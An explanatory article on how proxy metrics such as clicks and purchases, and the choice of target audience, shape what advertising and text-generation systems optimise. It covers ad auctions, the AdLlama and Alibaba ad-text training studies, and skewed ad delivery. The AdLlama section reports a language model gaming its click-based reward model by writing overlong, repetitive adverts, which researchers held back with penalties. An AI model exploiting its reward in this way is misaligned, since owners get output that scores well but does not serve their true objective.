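# How proxy metrics and target audience choice shape what an optimising AI system pursues

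## What is a proxy metric, and why does its fit depend on the audience?

Online shops, advertising platforms and subscription services use software to choose which advert, product or message each visitor sees, and some now use it to write the message as well. The software gives each option an expected score and favours the highest. The owner's *true objective*, such as profit over several years or customers receiving sound advice, is usually harder to put into a number. A *proxy metric* is a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the true objective, such as clicks, purchases or thumbs-up ratings. When a higher score on the proxy fails to advance the true objective as the owner intended, it is a *mis-specified proxy*.

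The same metric can work well with one group of people and badly with another. The *target audience* is the people an owner wants a system to reach, or the people whose reactions train it. A *segment* is a part of that audience with shared traits, such as first-time visitors. Systems also differ in *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard they search for higher values of their metric. A program that writes ten thousand headlines and keeps the top scorer applies far more pressure than a manager who picks the better of two.

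Firms usually compare options with an *A/B test*, an experiment that assigns people at random to two versions and compares the results. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine at technology companies, where a team tries a new feature on some users and the company releases it to everyone if the test suggests that it improves their experience. Ideally the company would judge each test by its *north star metric*, the measure it treats as closest to its true objective, but this metric is slow and noisy. Chou (2026), writing from Netflix in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives customer conversions and user retention as examples. Chou describes a proxy as an approximation of the north star that uses inputs that respond more readily to product changes, such as user engagement. Even a north star can differ from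 the true objective, since retention, for example, includes subscribers who forgot to cancel.

### From view to kept purchase

In online selling, the common proxies measure different steps in a sequence. A person sees an advert or a product listing (an *impression*), clicks on it, buys, and then keeps the purchase or returns it. The *click-through rate* (CTR) measures the step from view to click. Google's help page for advertisers, *Clickthrough rate (CTR)*, defines it as clicks divided by impressions, so 5 clicks on 100 impressions make a CTR of 5%.

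A *conversion* is whatever action the seller counts as success. The survey *User Response Prediction in Online Advertising* (2021) lists purchases, subscriptions, registrations and software installations. A conversion can also be a much smaller action. In the Google Search campaigns behind *Into the Unknown* (2026), it was a second click, on the advertiser's own website, and the target average price was $2.50 per conversion. The denominator of the conversion rate also varies. *Into the Unknown* divides conversions by impressions, while Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, divide purchases by clicks. If 1,000 impressions bring 50 clicks and 5 purchases, the conversion rate is 0.5% by the first method and 10% by the second.

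Clicks can be a poor guide to purchases even when nobody is gaming the metric. *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026) examines products that stand out visually from their neighbours on a results page. Greater distinctiveness was associated with a lower chance that a click led to a purchase or an addition to the shopping cart. The difference was 0.77 percentage points from a base of 11.6%, or about 7% in relative terms. One explanation is that eye-catching listings attract extra clicks only from curious people, so sales do not rise. Another is that they help people notice products they would otherwise have missed, and some of these extra visitors buy, though less often than the average clicker. The estimated effect on total demand fell between the two predictions and did not rule out either. There is also weak evidence (p = 0.04, unadjusted for multiple tests)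 that the lower purchase rate is concentrated among products that fit the shopper's search poorly.

In *Clicks Versus Conversion*, Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025) describe a live experiment with the "similar items" box at the Swiss online retailer Digitec Galaxus. They trained three ranking models to predict clicks, additions to the cart and orders, respectively, using the same features and three million product views for each model. A fourth group of visitors saw products in order of similarity, with no ranking model. Over twelve days, with about 1.8 million displays of the box per group, the model trained on orders raised the value of sales more than five times as much as the model trained on clicks, but it lost a small, statistically significant share of clicks.

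The setting partly explains the size of that ratio. The similarity ordering already captured most of what predicts clicks, so the click model failed to raise even clicks, and the test compared orders with a click metric that had little room to improve. Weiss and colleagues also note that they studied one company for less than two weeks, though they report that their earlier tests agreed. They measured gross merchandise value, which is usually defined as sales before returns are subtracted.

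Luo and colleagues study that last step using data from the Chinese shopping app Taobao. They count a purchase only if no refund follows, so their *net conversion rate* is the conversion rate multiplied by (1 − refund rate). Products with higher conversion rates generally had lower refund rates, which is reassuring if purchases are the proxy. But the refund rate rose again in the top group, products that converted more than 80% of their clicks, and a system that maximises conversions will favour that group. I would be cautious about this pattern because the data set deliberately over-samples active users with high refund rates, and a product can also reach an 80% conversion rate by having very few clicks.

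### Why owners settle for a proxy

Delay and scarcity make it hard to avoid these gaps by waiting for the real outcome. Conversions are rare compared with impressions or clicks (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026, *MTL-MHOL*), and they often come long after the click. A firm that trains a model on last night's clicks will label some future buyers as non-buyers. If it waits until every purchase has come in, the model learns from behaviour that may be out of date.

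Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, describes the same problem for A/B tests. A retailer enrols customers in an email experiment over four weeks and measures whether each customer makes a purchase within two weeks of the email. Website visits and cart additions appear within a day or two. At a review 2.8 weeks in, the purchase window has closed for only two sevenths of the customers enrolled so far. The team can wait until week six or decide based on the early signals. Outcomes such as retention or lifetime value may take 30, 60 or 90 days to measure.

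Noise is a separate obstacle, and it remains even when the outcome arrives on time. A subscription service can see at the end of a test who has stayed, but Chou observes that the vast majority of product changes move retention too little for an ordinary test to detect. The standard formula for sample size shows why. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect τ, each version needs about

n = 2(z + 0.84)²ω / τ²

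people, where ω is the variance of the outcome between individuals and z is the threshold for statistical significance (1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%). Suppose a service keeps 90% of its members, so that ω = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Detecting a rise to 91% takes roughly 11,000 members per version. Detecting a rise to 90.1% takes about 1.1 million.

Some outcomes cost too much to collect for everyone, such as survey answers or shop purchases that need matching to online records. Others leave no usable record. A person who gets bad tax advice from a chatbot may press thumbs-up at once and learn of the mistake from the tax office a year later.

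So a proxy has to be sensitive as well as faithful, and the two qualities compete. Tripuraneni and colleagues put them into one expression. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its *observed* effect in a test and the *true* effect on the long-term outcome, which works out as

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise/signal).

Here ρ is the correlation, across many experiments, between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the long-term outcome. "Noise" is the sampling variance of the proxy's effect in the test at hand, and "signal" is how much the proxy's true effects vary between experiments. An accurate but noisy metric with ρ = 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8 scores 0.30, while a cruder one with ρ = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.25 scores 0.45. In a test a hundred times larger, the noise is a hundred times smaller, and the scores become 0.87 and 0.50. The better proxy therefore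 depends on the size of the test. It also depends on which experiments were used to estimate ρ, because the method assumes that a new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this assumption strong, though they found no significant evidence against it in their own company's tests.

### When the measure becomes the target

A correlation from past data has another weakness, known as *Goodhart's law*: a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart presented the idea at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers in 1976, and its bibliography lists his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to what became the law. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, where statistical regularities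 break down when a government uses them for control. The idea also applies to software, because a search for high scores also finds options that score well for the wrong reasons.

People have a related habit called *surrogation*, in which managers act as though the measure were the goal. Choi, Hecht and Tayler coined the term in *Lost in Translation* (2012), and their two experiments supported the prediction that surrogation is more common when pay depends on a single measure than when it depends on several.

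### Three pitches and two audiences

An invented example shows how much the audience matters even when nobody games the metric. A shop earns $40 on each sale the customer keeps and loses $20 on each return. Its true objective is net margin. It has three pitches for the same product: P1 is a teaser, P2 overstates what the product does, and P3 describes it accurately. The two audiences are casual browsers and informed buyers, who know roughly what they need. The purchases include those people would have made without a pitch.

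| Audience (1,000 people) | Pitch | Clicks | Purchases | Returns | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual browsers | P1, teasing | 60 | 6 | 1 | $180 |
| Casual browsers | P2, overstated | 40 | 12 | 6 | $120 |
| Casual browsers | P3, accurate | 20 | 8 | 1 | $260 |
| Informed buyers | P1, teasing | 30 | 6 | 1 | $180 |
| Informed buyers | P2, overstated | 25 | 10 | 6 | $40 |
| Informed buyers | P3, accurate | 50 | 20 | 1 | $740 |

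For P2 among browsers, 12 purchases less 6 returns leave 6 kept sales, which bring in $240, and the returns take away $120.

With informed buyers, P3 gets the most clicks, the most purchases and the highest net margin, so it hardly matters which of these metrics the shop uses. With browsers, P1 gets the most clicks, P2 the most purchases and P3 the highest net margin. Purchases come later in the chain than clicks but are the worse guide here, because choosing by purchases gives the shop a pitch worth $120, while choosing by clicks gives it one worth $180. P3 has the highest rate of purchases *per click* with browsers (40%, against 30% for P2), but with informed buyers P2 and P3 tie at 40%, although P2 earns $40 and P3 earns $740.

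Now suppose the audience is mixed and everyone sees the same pitch. Let b be the share of browsers. Per 1,000 people, P1 gets 30 + 30b clicks and P3 gets 50 − 30b, so P1 gets the most clicks once b exceeds one third. P2 gets 10 + 2b purchases and P3 gets 20 − 12b, so P2 gets the most purchases once b exceeds about 71%. P3 has the highest net margin at every mix. If 60% of a shop's visitors are browsers, P3 leads on both purchases and net margin, so the shop could adopt purchases as its metric, check the choice against net margin and find nothing wrong. If a new campaign then raised the share of browsers to 80%, the shop would switch to P2 based on purchases and earn $104 per 1,000 visitors instead of $356.

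A proxy can still mislead when the system personalises its pitches. A system that picks a pitch for each segment by purchases shows P2 to browsers and P3 to informed buyers. With 500 people of each kind, purchases rise from 14 to 16 compared with showing everyone P3, but net margin falls from $500 to $430. The shop's dashboard would show this as a 14% improvement. With the same mix, personalising by clicks raises net margin from $180 to $460, because informed buyers see P3 instead of P1, the pitch that clicks would select for everyone.

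Which pitches are available matters as much as the mix of people. If the shop forbids overstated claims and drops P2, purchases select P3 with both audiences and become a good metric. If the shop instead has P1 and P2 but no P3, clicks select the right pitch with both audiences and purchases select the wrong one with both. Even kept purchases can mislead in that case, because among browsers P2 has six and P1 has five, but P2 earns less after the cost of its returns. A system that writes its own pitches changes the available set as it runs. Purchases might work well as a metric for months, then fail with browsers when the system first writes a pitch like P2.

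### Fit in statistical terms

Statisticians call a stand-in outcome a *surrogate* and set a strict condition for a valid one. In Chen's version, once you know a person's traits and surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received must not change the expected outcome. The condition fails whenever the treatment also affects the outcome without going through the surrogate, which Chen describes as common in practice. It fails for purchases in the invented shop because browsers keep 88% of what they buy after seeing P3 but only half of what they buy after P2. For informed buyers, the figures are 95% and 40%. Purchases by informed buyers still select the right pitch because P3 leads by so much, so a proxy can be too poor to estimate an effect but good enough to choose between the available options.

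Medical researchers have met the audience problem too. Knowlton and Parast (2025), in *Assessing Surrogate Heterogeneity in Real World Data Using Meta-Learners*, use *surrogate heterogeneity* for the case in which a surrogate can validly replace the real outcome for some individuals but not for others. They measure its strength separately for people with traits x:

R(x) = 1 − Δ_S(x) / Δ(x)

Δ(x) is the treatment's total effect on the real outcome for such people, and Δ_S(x) is the effect that remains after adjusting for the treatment's effect on the surrogate. A value near 1 means the surrogate accounts for nearly all of the effect.

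The formula applies to the shop's figures, with purchases as the surrogate and net margin as the outcome. For a switch from the teasing pitch to the accurate one, R is 0.81 among browsers and 0.93 among informed buyers, so purchases are a good proxy in both groups. For a switch from the teasing pitch to the overstated one, purchases double among browsers but net margin falls by a third, so R is −1. Only the alternative pitch differs between the two comparisons among browsers. Whether purchases are a good proxy therefore depends on both the audience and the options being compared.

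Knowlton and Parast worry most about researchers validating a surrogate in one study and then relying on it in another study where it suits the participants poorly. A shop does much the same when it tests a metric on its regular customers and then uses it to win new ones.

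## How does a chosen metric become what the system optimises?

A metric on a dashboard becomes what the software optimises only when someone connects it to the software's choices. An advertiser can select it as a goal on an advertising platform, which then bids for viewers to meet that goal. A developer can train a text generator on records of which wording scored well. The owner of an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, can write the goal into the agent's instructions.

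### Selecting a goal in an advert auction

When someone scrolls to a spot where an advert can appear, the platform holds an auction among the adverts eligible for that person. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes the process on Facebook and Instagram. The advertiser chooses a business objective, an audience and the content of the advert. Each time the advert could appear, machine learning models predict how likely this person is to take the action the advertiser wants, using signals such as earlier clicks and app installs. Other models score the advert's quality from people's feedback, such as hiding it, and from signs of low quality such as sensationalised language. The advert with the greatest "total value" wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

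total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

Meta's engineers use a shorter version in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They add an "advertiser bid", the monetary value of the impression to the advertiser, to a "quality bid" that reflects the user's experience. The advertiser bid presumably already includes the action rate, since an impression is worth more to an advertiser when a sale is more likely.

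According to Meta's *Bidding overview* (updated June 2026), the platform uses the selected "optimization goal" to decide who gets the advert. It calculates an effective bid using the estimated action rate, which is the probability of achieving that goal. The options include impressions, link clicks, landing page views, post engagement, app installs, leads, conversions and purchase value. The campaign's stated objective does not directly affect the bid. In one of Meta's examples, two campaigns both have app installs as their objective. The one optimising for reach spends about $10 on 1,000 daily unique views, while the one optimising for installs spends $10 on each install.

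An advertiser can therefore label a campaign one way and optimise it another. In Meta's list for its older campaign types, a campaign with the objective "conversions" could be optimised for link clicks or post engagement, which covers likes, comments, shares and most other actions. Jon Loomer's *21 Performance Goals*, a practitioner's guide, advises picking the goal that most closely matches the desired action, because Meta will not pursue purchases as a secondary goal. If an advertiser with a sales objective selects impressions, Meta shows a warning but still optimises for impressions.

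The invented shop from the previous section shows how the formula works. Suppose its three pitches compete for a slot shown to casual browsers, and the platform predicts the browsers' behaviour perfectly. The shop bids either $0.50 per click or $5 per purchase, and the platform rates the accurate pitch higher on quality. Values are per 1,000 impressions.

| Pitch | Quality score | Total value, goal = clicks | Total value, goal = purchases |
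|---|---|---|---|
| P1, teasing | $10 | $30 + $10 = **$40** | $30 + $10 = $40 |
| P2, overstated | $10 | $20 + $10 = $30 | $60 + $10 = **$70** |
| P3, accurate | $25 | $10 + $25 = $35 | $40 + $25 = $65 |

Switching the goal from clicks to purchases changes the winner from the teasing pitch to the overstated one. The quality score almost makes the accurate pitch win, but the formula adds quality instead of multiplying by it, so quality matters less as bids rise. With these figures, the accurate pitch wins on purchases at any bid below $3.75, and the overstated pitch wins at any higher bid. A seller who values each purchase more would therefore be more likely to get the pitch that causes returns.

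Clicks can affect which adverts win Google's search auction even when the seller wants only purchases. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors: the bid, which is the most an advertiser will pay for a click; the quality of the advert and its landing page; minimum thresholds; the competition; the context of the search; and the expected effect of extras such as phone numbers. The quality measurements can include expected click-through rate. Sellers who want purchases can use the automated strategies in Google's *Smart Bidding*, which optimise for conversions or their value in every auction, using signals such as device, location and time of day. Put simply, the software converts a price per conversion into a price per click. If a seller will pay $40 for a conversion and the model predicts that 5% of clicks from similar searchers will convert, the software can bid $2 per click. The advert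 still competes partly on expected click-through rate, so a teasing headline can help it win even though the seller asked only for conversions. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* also lists campaign goals alongside bids and quality score, and offers advertisers the option of paying only for conversions.

Platforms keep improving the predictions behind these auctions, so their systems optimise more strongly for whatever goal the advertiser picked. Meta (2026) reports that in late 2025 Instagram began using a ranking model comparable in scale to a large language model, and that the model raised conversions by 3% and click-through rate by 5% for targeted users. If both figures cover the same impressions, the share of clicks that led to a conversion fell by about 2%.

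An auction can learn a lot about individual people and moments, but only from recorded events. Meta's *Optimizing your app ad* explains that if an app developer chooses conversions as the goal, Meta will show the advert to people likely to buy something in the app after installing it. It also recommends that developers attach a predicted lifetime value to records of free trials and subscriptions. This brings the goal closer to profit, although the prediction is itself a proxy. Google's *About Smart Bidding* also notes that some strategies need a minimum volume of past conversions to work best, so a firm that sells a few expensive machines a year may have to optimise for enquiries or clicks.

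The advertiser also has little chance of checking the calculation. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's machine learning controls every value in the formula, and that Meta usually bids on the advertiser's behalf without reporting the bid for each user.

### Training a text generator on clicks: AdLlama

Unlike an auction, which chooses among existing adverts, a text generator can write new ones to suit the metric. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model trained at Meta on click-through rates. The model suggests variations on a text that an advertiser types into a tool, and the advertiser selects up to five versions to run, with or without edits. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best.

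Meta launched the tool in November 2023 with a model trained to imitate curated examples. A larger language model had written these examples by following instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question", and a second version added examples written by human contractors. Both versions learned what good advertising copy was supposed to look like, with no data on how people responded to it.

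Meta already had such data, because advertisers often tested several human-written texts with the same image, title and targeting. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each. They built about 7 million pairs that differed only in the body text, and in each pair they marked the text with the higher click-through rate as preferred. Keeping everything else fixed matters because a restaurant's advert may get more clicks than an estate agent's for reasons unrelated to its wording.

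They used the pairs to train a *reward model*, a model that predicts a score, which then serves as the training signal for another model. It gives each text a score r, and the gap between two scores determines the probability that text A has a higher CTR than text B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed winners as probable as possible. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting each text's CTR directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

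The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of the pairs it had not seen in training. Noise in the data probably explains part of this low figure. At a CTR of 3%, 2,000 impressions bring about 60 clicks, and chance alone typically moves that count by about 13%. Purchases would be much noisier. If one click in ten leads to a purchase, the same impressions bring about six purchases, and chance typically moves that count by about 40%. Jiang and colleagues say they used CTR as a proxy for the true goal, conversion rate, because conversions are so sparse that they found the rate far noisier to work with.

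### Reward, distance and length

The next step was *reinforcement learning*, in which the language model writes texts, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. For an original advert x and a generated variation y, the training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref) − α · length(y).

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, π is the new model, still in training, and π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before this stage. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the new model's choices have moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over texts that the new model writes, of the logarithm of (new probability ÷ reference probability), and it is zero when the two models behave identically. Suppose the reference model opens 10% of its adverts with a question. If the new model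 does so in 50% of its adverts, this habit alone makes the divergence at least 0.51. At 90%, it is at least 1.76. The weight β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for the kind of text it learned from. A language model that moves far enough away can find strange text with a high score that no one would click on. For this objective, the ideal solution has a known form:

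π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp[(r(x, y) − α · length(y)) / β].

A lower β increases optimisation pressure. If the reward model gives one text a 57% chance of beating another of equal length, the first text's score is 0.28 higher. With β at 0.28, ideal training multiplies the odds of writing the first text rather than the second by 2.7. With β at 0.028, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so a slight preference becomes a near-certain choice. These β values are illustrative, and real training usually stops short of the ideal solution. Under the formula, a text the reference model would never write also stays at zero probability, however many clicks it would get.

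The third term subtracts α for every *token* (a word or piece of a word). Jiang and colleagues added it because the model tended to write overlong adverts. A likely cause is that the reward model gave longer texts higher scores, perhaps because they had won more of the historical comparisons. The KL penalty limited this tendency but did not stop it, since longer texts can still resemble ordinary adverts. The developers had to add a preference for brevity themselves because the click data did not provide one.

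Even with both penalties, longer training kept raising the reward model's score but made the text less readable, with irrelevant or repetitive passages, so Jiang and colleagues chose an earlier saved version of the model. They monitored training with a second reward model trained on different data and collected a small number of human preference judgements.

Earlier work had found that accuracy may also need its own term in the reward. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) traces training on predicted click-through rate back to 2019. It also describes a 2021 system whose reward penalised attractive but unsupported phrases such as "free shipping" and "official site". Without that penalty, the share of texts with unfaithful claims rose significantly.

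### The Facebook trial

Jiang and colleagues compared AdLlama with the second imitation model in an A/B test on 34,849 advertisers in the United States, from 16 February to 25 April 2024. They assigned advertisers at random and counted clicks and impressions on Facebook's mobile feed for every *direct-response* advert each advertiser created in that time. Direct-response adverts seek an immediate action, such as a click, purchase, sign-up or donation.

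Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher CTR (p = 0.0296), roughly a rise from 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the trial is fairly good evidence of an improvement but a poor estimate of its size. Comparing total clicks and impressions without adjusting for advertisers' earlier performance gave a larger gap, 3.04% against 3.44%. Clicks per advertiser rose, with no clear change in impressions.

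Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, although the number of adverts stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions more. But the extra variations also gave the delivery system more versions to choose from, which alone could raise CTR. The 6.7% increase in CTR is therefore the effect of giving advertisers a different tool, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of the wording itself. The comparison was with another language model, so it does not show that AdLlama writes better adverts than people do.

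Jiang and colleagues reported clicks, impressions, adverts and variations, but not conversions, sales, returns or profit. They also did not report whether the texts were accurate or how people felt after clicking. Yet they call the higher CTR a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That would follow if the additional clicks led to purchases about as often as the others, but the trial did not test this. There is reason to doubt it, because clicks on the eye-catching listings in the previous section led to purchases less often.

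This kind of training can teach a model which wording attracts clicks across many advertisers, but not which clicks came from satisfied customers, because the reward model never receives that information. AdLlama also learned from a fixed set of past adverts, so it could not try a new style and learn from the response. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding the results of generated adverts in further rounds of training, which would help the model follow new trends and would also optimise it more strongly for CTR.

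### Competing with human-written titles

A system at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba learned from tests of its own output. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) generated five titles for each of 200,000 products by imitating the style of titles that had done well. They tested these against the human-written titles for two weeks on 5% of the platform's traffic. Whenever a generated title had the higher click-through rate (CTR), they added the pair to the training data, with the generated title marked as preferred.

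Their method has no separate reward model. It builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs themselves by minimising

−log σ( β · [ log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) ] ).

Here w is the winning title, l is the losing title, and σ is the same S-shaped function that turned score gaps into probabilities for AdLlama. The bracket measures how much more training has raised the winner's probability than the loser's, relative to the reference model. Multiplied by β, the bracket replaces the gap between two reward scores. The reference model limits drift much as the KL penalty does.

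Noise was a serious problem here too. In an offline study, models trained on products with at most 100 page views ranked pairs correctly 52.3% of the time, versus 57.6% for those trained on products with more than 500. With five candidates per product, some titles will also beat the human-written one by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore ran an identical second test in parallel and gave a pair full weight if the same title won both tests and half weight otherwise. They also gave more weight to pairs with a larger gain in CTR.

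They then tested several methods on a million new products, again for two weeks and on 5% of traffic.

| Method | Products where the generated title beat the human one | Change in CTR from human titles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no further training | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the style of one successful title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Copying the winning titles from the test | 52.3% | +0.92% |
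| Standard DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO with weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.76% |

This comparison is more demanding than AdLlama's because the baseline was human writing. Feedback from shoppers clearly helped, since the methods that used winning titles from the test all beat the human titles on CTR and the two that did not use them fell short. The gain was smaller at full scale. Since Alibaba began using the system across the platform in late 2024, CTR has been 1.11% higher than with human titles, and revenue per thousand impressions has been 1.02% higher.

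The revenue gain could come from the extra clicks alone, so it does not necessarily mean that the system helps sales. If advertisers pay for each click, as they commonly do, 1.11% more clicks at nearly the same price bring the platform about 1% more revenue whether or not anyone buys. Chen and colleagues do not report purchase data. They describe the human titles as informative but stuffed with keywords, and the generated ones as concise and engaging. A shorter title may be easier to read, or it may leave out a detail that people then click to find, and CTR rises in either case.

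### Writing the goal into an agent's instructions

An owner can also state a goal in words, without changing the model. The instruction becomes part of the model's input, and the model relies on what it learned about selling in training. The goal can therefore be something that no event log records. "Find customers who will keep the product, and do not overstate what it does" is a usable instruction for a language model, whereas an advert auction would need a recorded event for that goal and AdLlama's method would need labelled pairs.

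The weakness is that an agent told to bring in lasting customers gets no feedback on which wording brings them to this particular shop. The nearest available evidence is the simple-prompt row in the table above, where CTR was almost 10% lower than with human writers. This is only a rough guide to current agents, because the model, Qwen-2.5-7B, is small and far behind those available in late 2026, and because writing titles from product information is a narrower task than running a campaign. A stronger model may write much better titles, but it would still have to guess what this platform's shoppers respond to.

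The owner can give the agent feedback by letting it read sales reports as it works. The agent can then adjust, at least while the results remain in its context or notes. However, if the reports show clicks and purchases but not returns, the agent has the same incomplete evidence as a system trained on those metrics, and its broader instruction does not supply the missing data.

Agents can also pass the goal on to an advertising auction. In a fully automated campaign, software would write the advert, choose among versions and bid for viewers, so the owner's chosen goal would be almost the only information the software had about what the owner wants.

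An agent that sets up a campaign through Meta's programming interface can only give instructions through the available fields. If it leaves the optimisation goal blank, Meta fills in a default based on the campaign's objective. For catalogue sales, one of the older objectives, the listed default was either conversions or link clicks. An owner might ask an agent for loyal customers, and the agent might write honest adverts to attract them. But if the campaign is optimised for link clicks, the auction will still favour people who are likely to click.

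## How does the metric decide which people are reached?

An advertiser's budget rarely covers everyone in the target audience. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* that Facebook therefore selects who sees an advert, based on the advertiser's goal and its own objectives, such as keeping people on the platform longer. *Delivery skew* is a difference between the audience an advertiser asked for and the people who see the advert. If a training college targets all adults in a city and 70% of the people who see its advert are men, delivery is skewed even though the college never mentioned gender.

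Isabel Corpus and Allison Koenecke describe three main causes of skew in who sees an advert in *Into the Unknown*. The platform predicts who will find an advert relevant, and its predictions may follow stereotypes. Advertisers compete harder for some groups, which makes those groups more expensive to reach. Groups can also differ in their *base rates of engagement*, meaning how often their members click or convert, and this can cause skew even when every prediction is accurate. Skew can occur even if the platform has no data on gender or race, because browsing history and past clicks often carry similar information.

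Selection can magnify a small difference between groups. Suppose a target audience has equal numbers of men and women, and the platform scores each person on how likely they are to click. The scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, but the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. If the budget covers the highest-scoring half of the audience, 54% of the viewers are men. If it covers only the top tenth, 59% are men, and if it covers only the top hundredth, 63% are. Stronger optimisation pressure therefore skews the audience further, even though people's behaviour hasn't changed.

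### Pictures and prices

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent over $8,500 on Facebook adverts to separate these causes. In one experiment, they ran one advert for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics at the same time, with the same budget and no gender targeting. On average, the bodybuilding advert's audience was over 75% male and the cosmetics advert's was over 90% female. When the adverts contained only a link, with no text or picture, the bodybuilding audience was 48% male and the cosmetics audience was 40% male. Adding text and a headline changed little, so the pictures accounted for most of the gap.

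Two further tests suggest that the platform did not learn this from viewers' clicks. When Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men and women clicked about as often as before. They also made some pictures 98% transparent, so that viewers saw a white square. Among all US adults on Facebook, adverts with invisible "masculine" pictures reached audiences that were about 60% men, compared with about 45% for "feminine" ones. Viewers could not react to a picture they could not see, so Facebook's software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would respond. Its predictions about who clicks on bodybuilding adverts may still have been right.

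Ali and colleagues used the same method for job adverts, with worrying results. They advertised 11 kinds of work, with five pictures for each, and asked Facebook to optimise for link clicks. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so they used voter records to build an audience of white people from some parts of North Carolina and Black people from others, then inferred race from location. The people who saw the lumber adverts were over 90% male and over 70% white, while those who saw the janitor adverts were over 65% female and over 75% Black. All the adverts targeted the same audience at the same time and faced the same competition, so prices alone cannot explain these differences. The results come from a small set of adverts run on Facebook in or before 2019.

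Prices can also skew who sees an advert. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) analysed a field test of an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertiser wanted gender-neutral delivery, but fewer women than men saw it. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute this to the high price of reaching younger women, whom many advertisers want to reach. An algorithm designed to get results cheaply will therefore show the advert to more men. Ali and colleagues note that women in that test had consistently higher click-through rates, which should have favoured them in a system that maximises clicks, but the higher price apparently outweighed this advantage.

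Ali and colleagues tested the explanation by running one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Audiences ranged from over 55% male at very low budgets to under 45% male at high ones. This fits the idea that advertisers with small budgets lose more of the auctions for women. An employer that cut its budget could reach an audience with a smaller share of women, even if it kept the same goal, advert and target audience.

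### The same jobs with two different goals

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested whether the advertiser's goal affects this skew. US law lets employers favour qualified people, so a platform could defend unequal delivery by arguing that one group was better qualified. To rule out that explanation, they paired jobs that require similar skills but have different gender balances. For example, 98% of delivery drivers at the pizza chain Domino's were men, while more than half of those at the grocery service Instacart were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealership and a jeweller.

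Both adverts in a pair ran at the same time for the same audience. With the goal set to "conversion", Facebook showed the advert for the job with more female workers to a larger share of women in all nine runs (three per pair). On LinkedIn, only one of nine runs had a statistically significant gap, and it was barely significant. Facebook's delivery therefore reproduced the existing differences between workforces, and qualifications could not explain this.

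Imana and colleagues then repeated the Facebook tests with the goal set to "reach", which aims to show the advert to as many people as possible. The gap shrank for all three pairs but remained statistically significant in seven of nine runs. They conclude that the conversion goal may increase skew. They ran the two goals at different times and on different parts of the audience, with only three runs per pair. Their "conversion" campaigns also used automated bidding set to maximise clicks, so the tests are closer to a comparison of clicks and impressions. The remaining skew under "reach" suggests that changing the goal only partly solves the problem. One possible reason is that Facebook's auction formula also includes a quality score, whatever goal the advertiser picks.

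### Clicks and conversions in a state campaign

Corpus and Koenecke studied a real campaign instead of test adverts. A US state agency advertised a website offering advice, support services and grants to people who run or want to start a small business. Women owned only 39% of US businesses in 2023, and the agency did not want to widen the gap. It wanted its adverts to reach men and women equally, in line with the state's population.

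A marketing firm had set up two Google Search campaigns for the agency, with the same adverts, keywords, location and average daily budget of $65. The firm told Google to maximise clicks in one campaign and conversions, which were second clicks on the agency's website, in the other. Corpus and Koenecke examined 31 weeks of results from 2024 and calculated the men's share of impressions among users Google labelled male or female, excluding those it labelled unknown.

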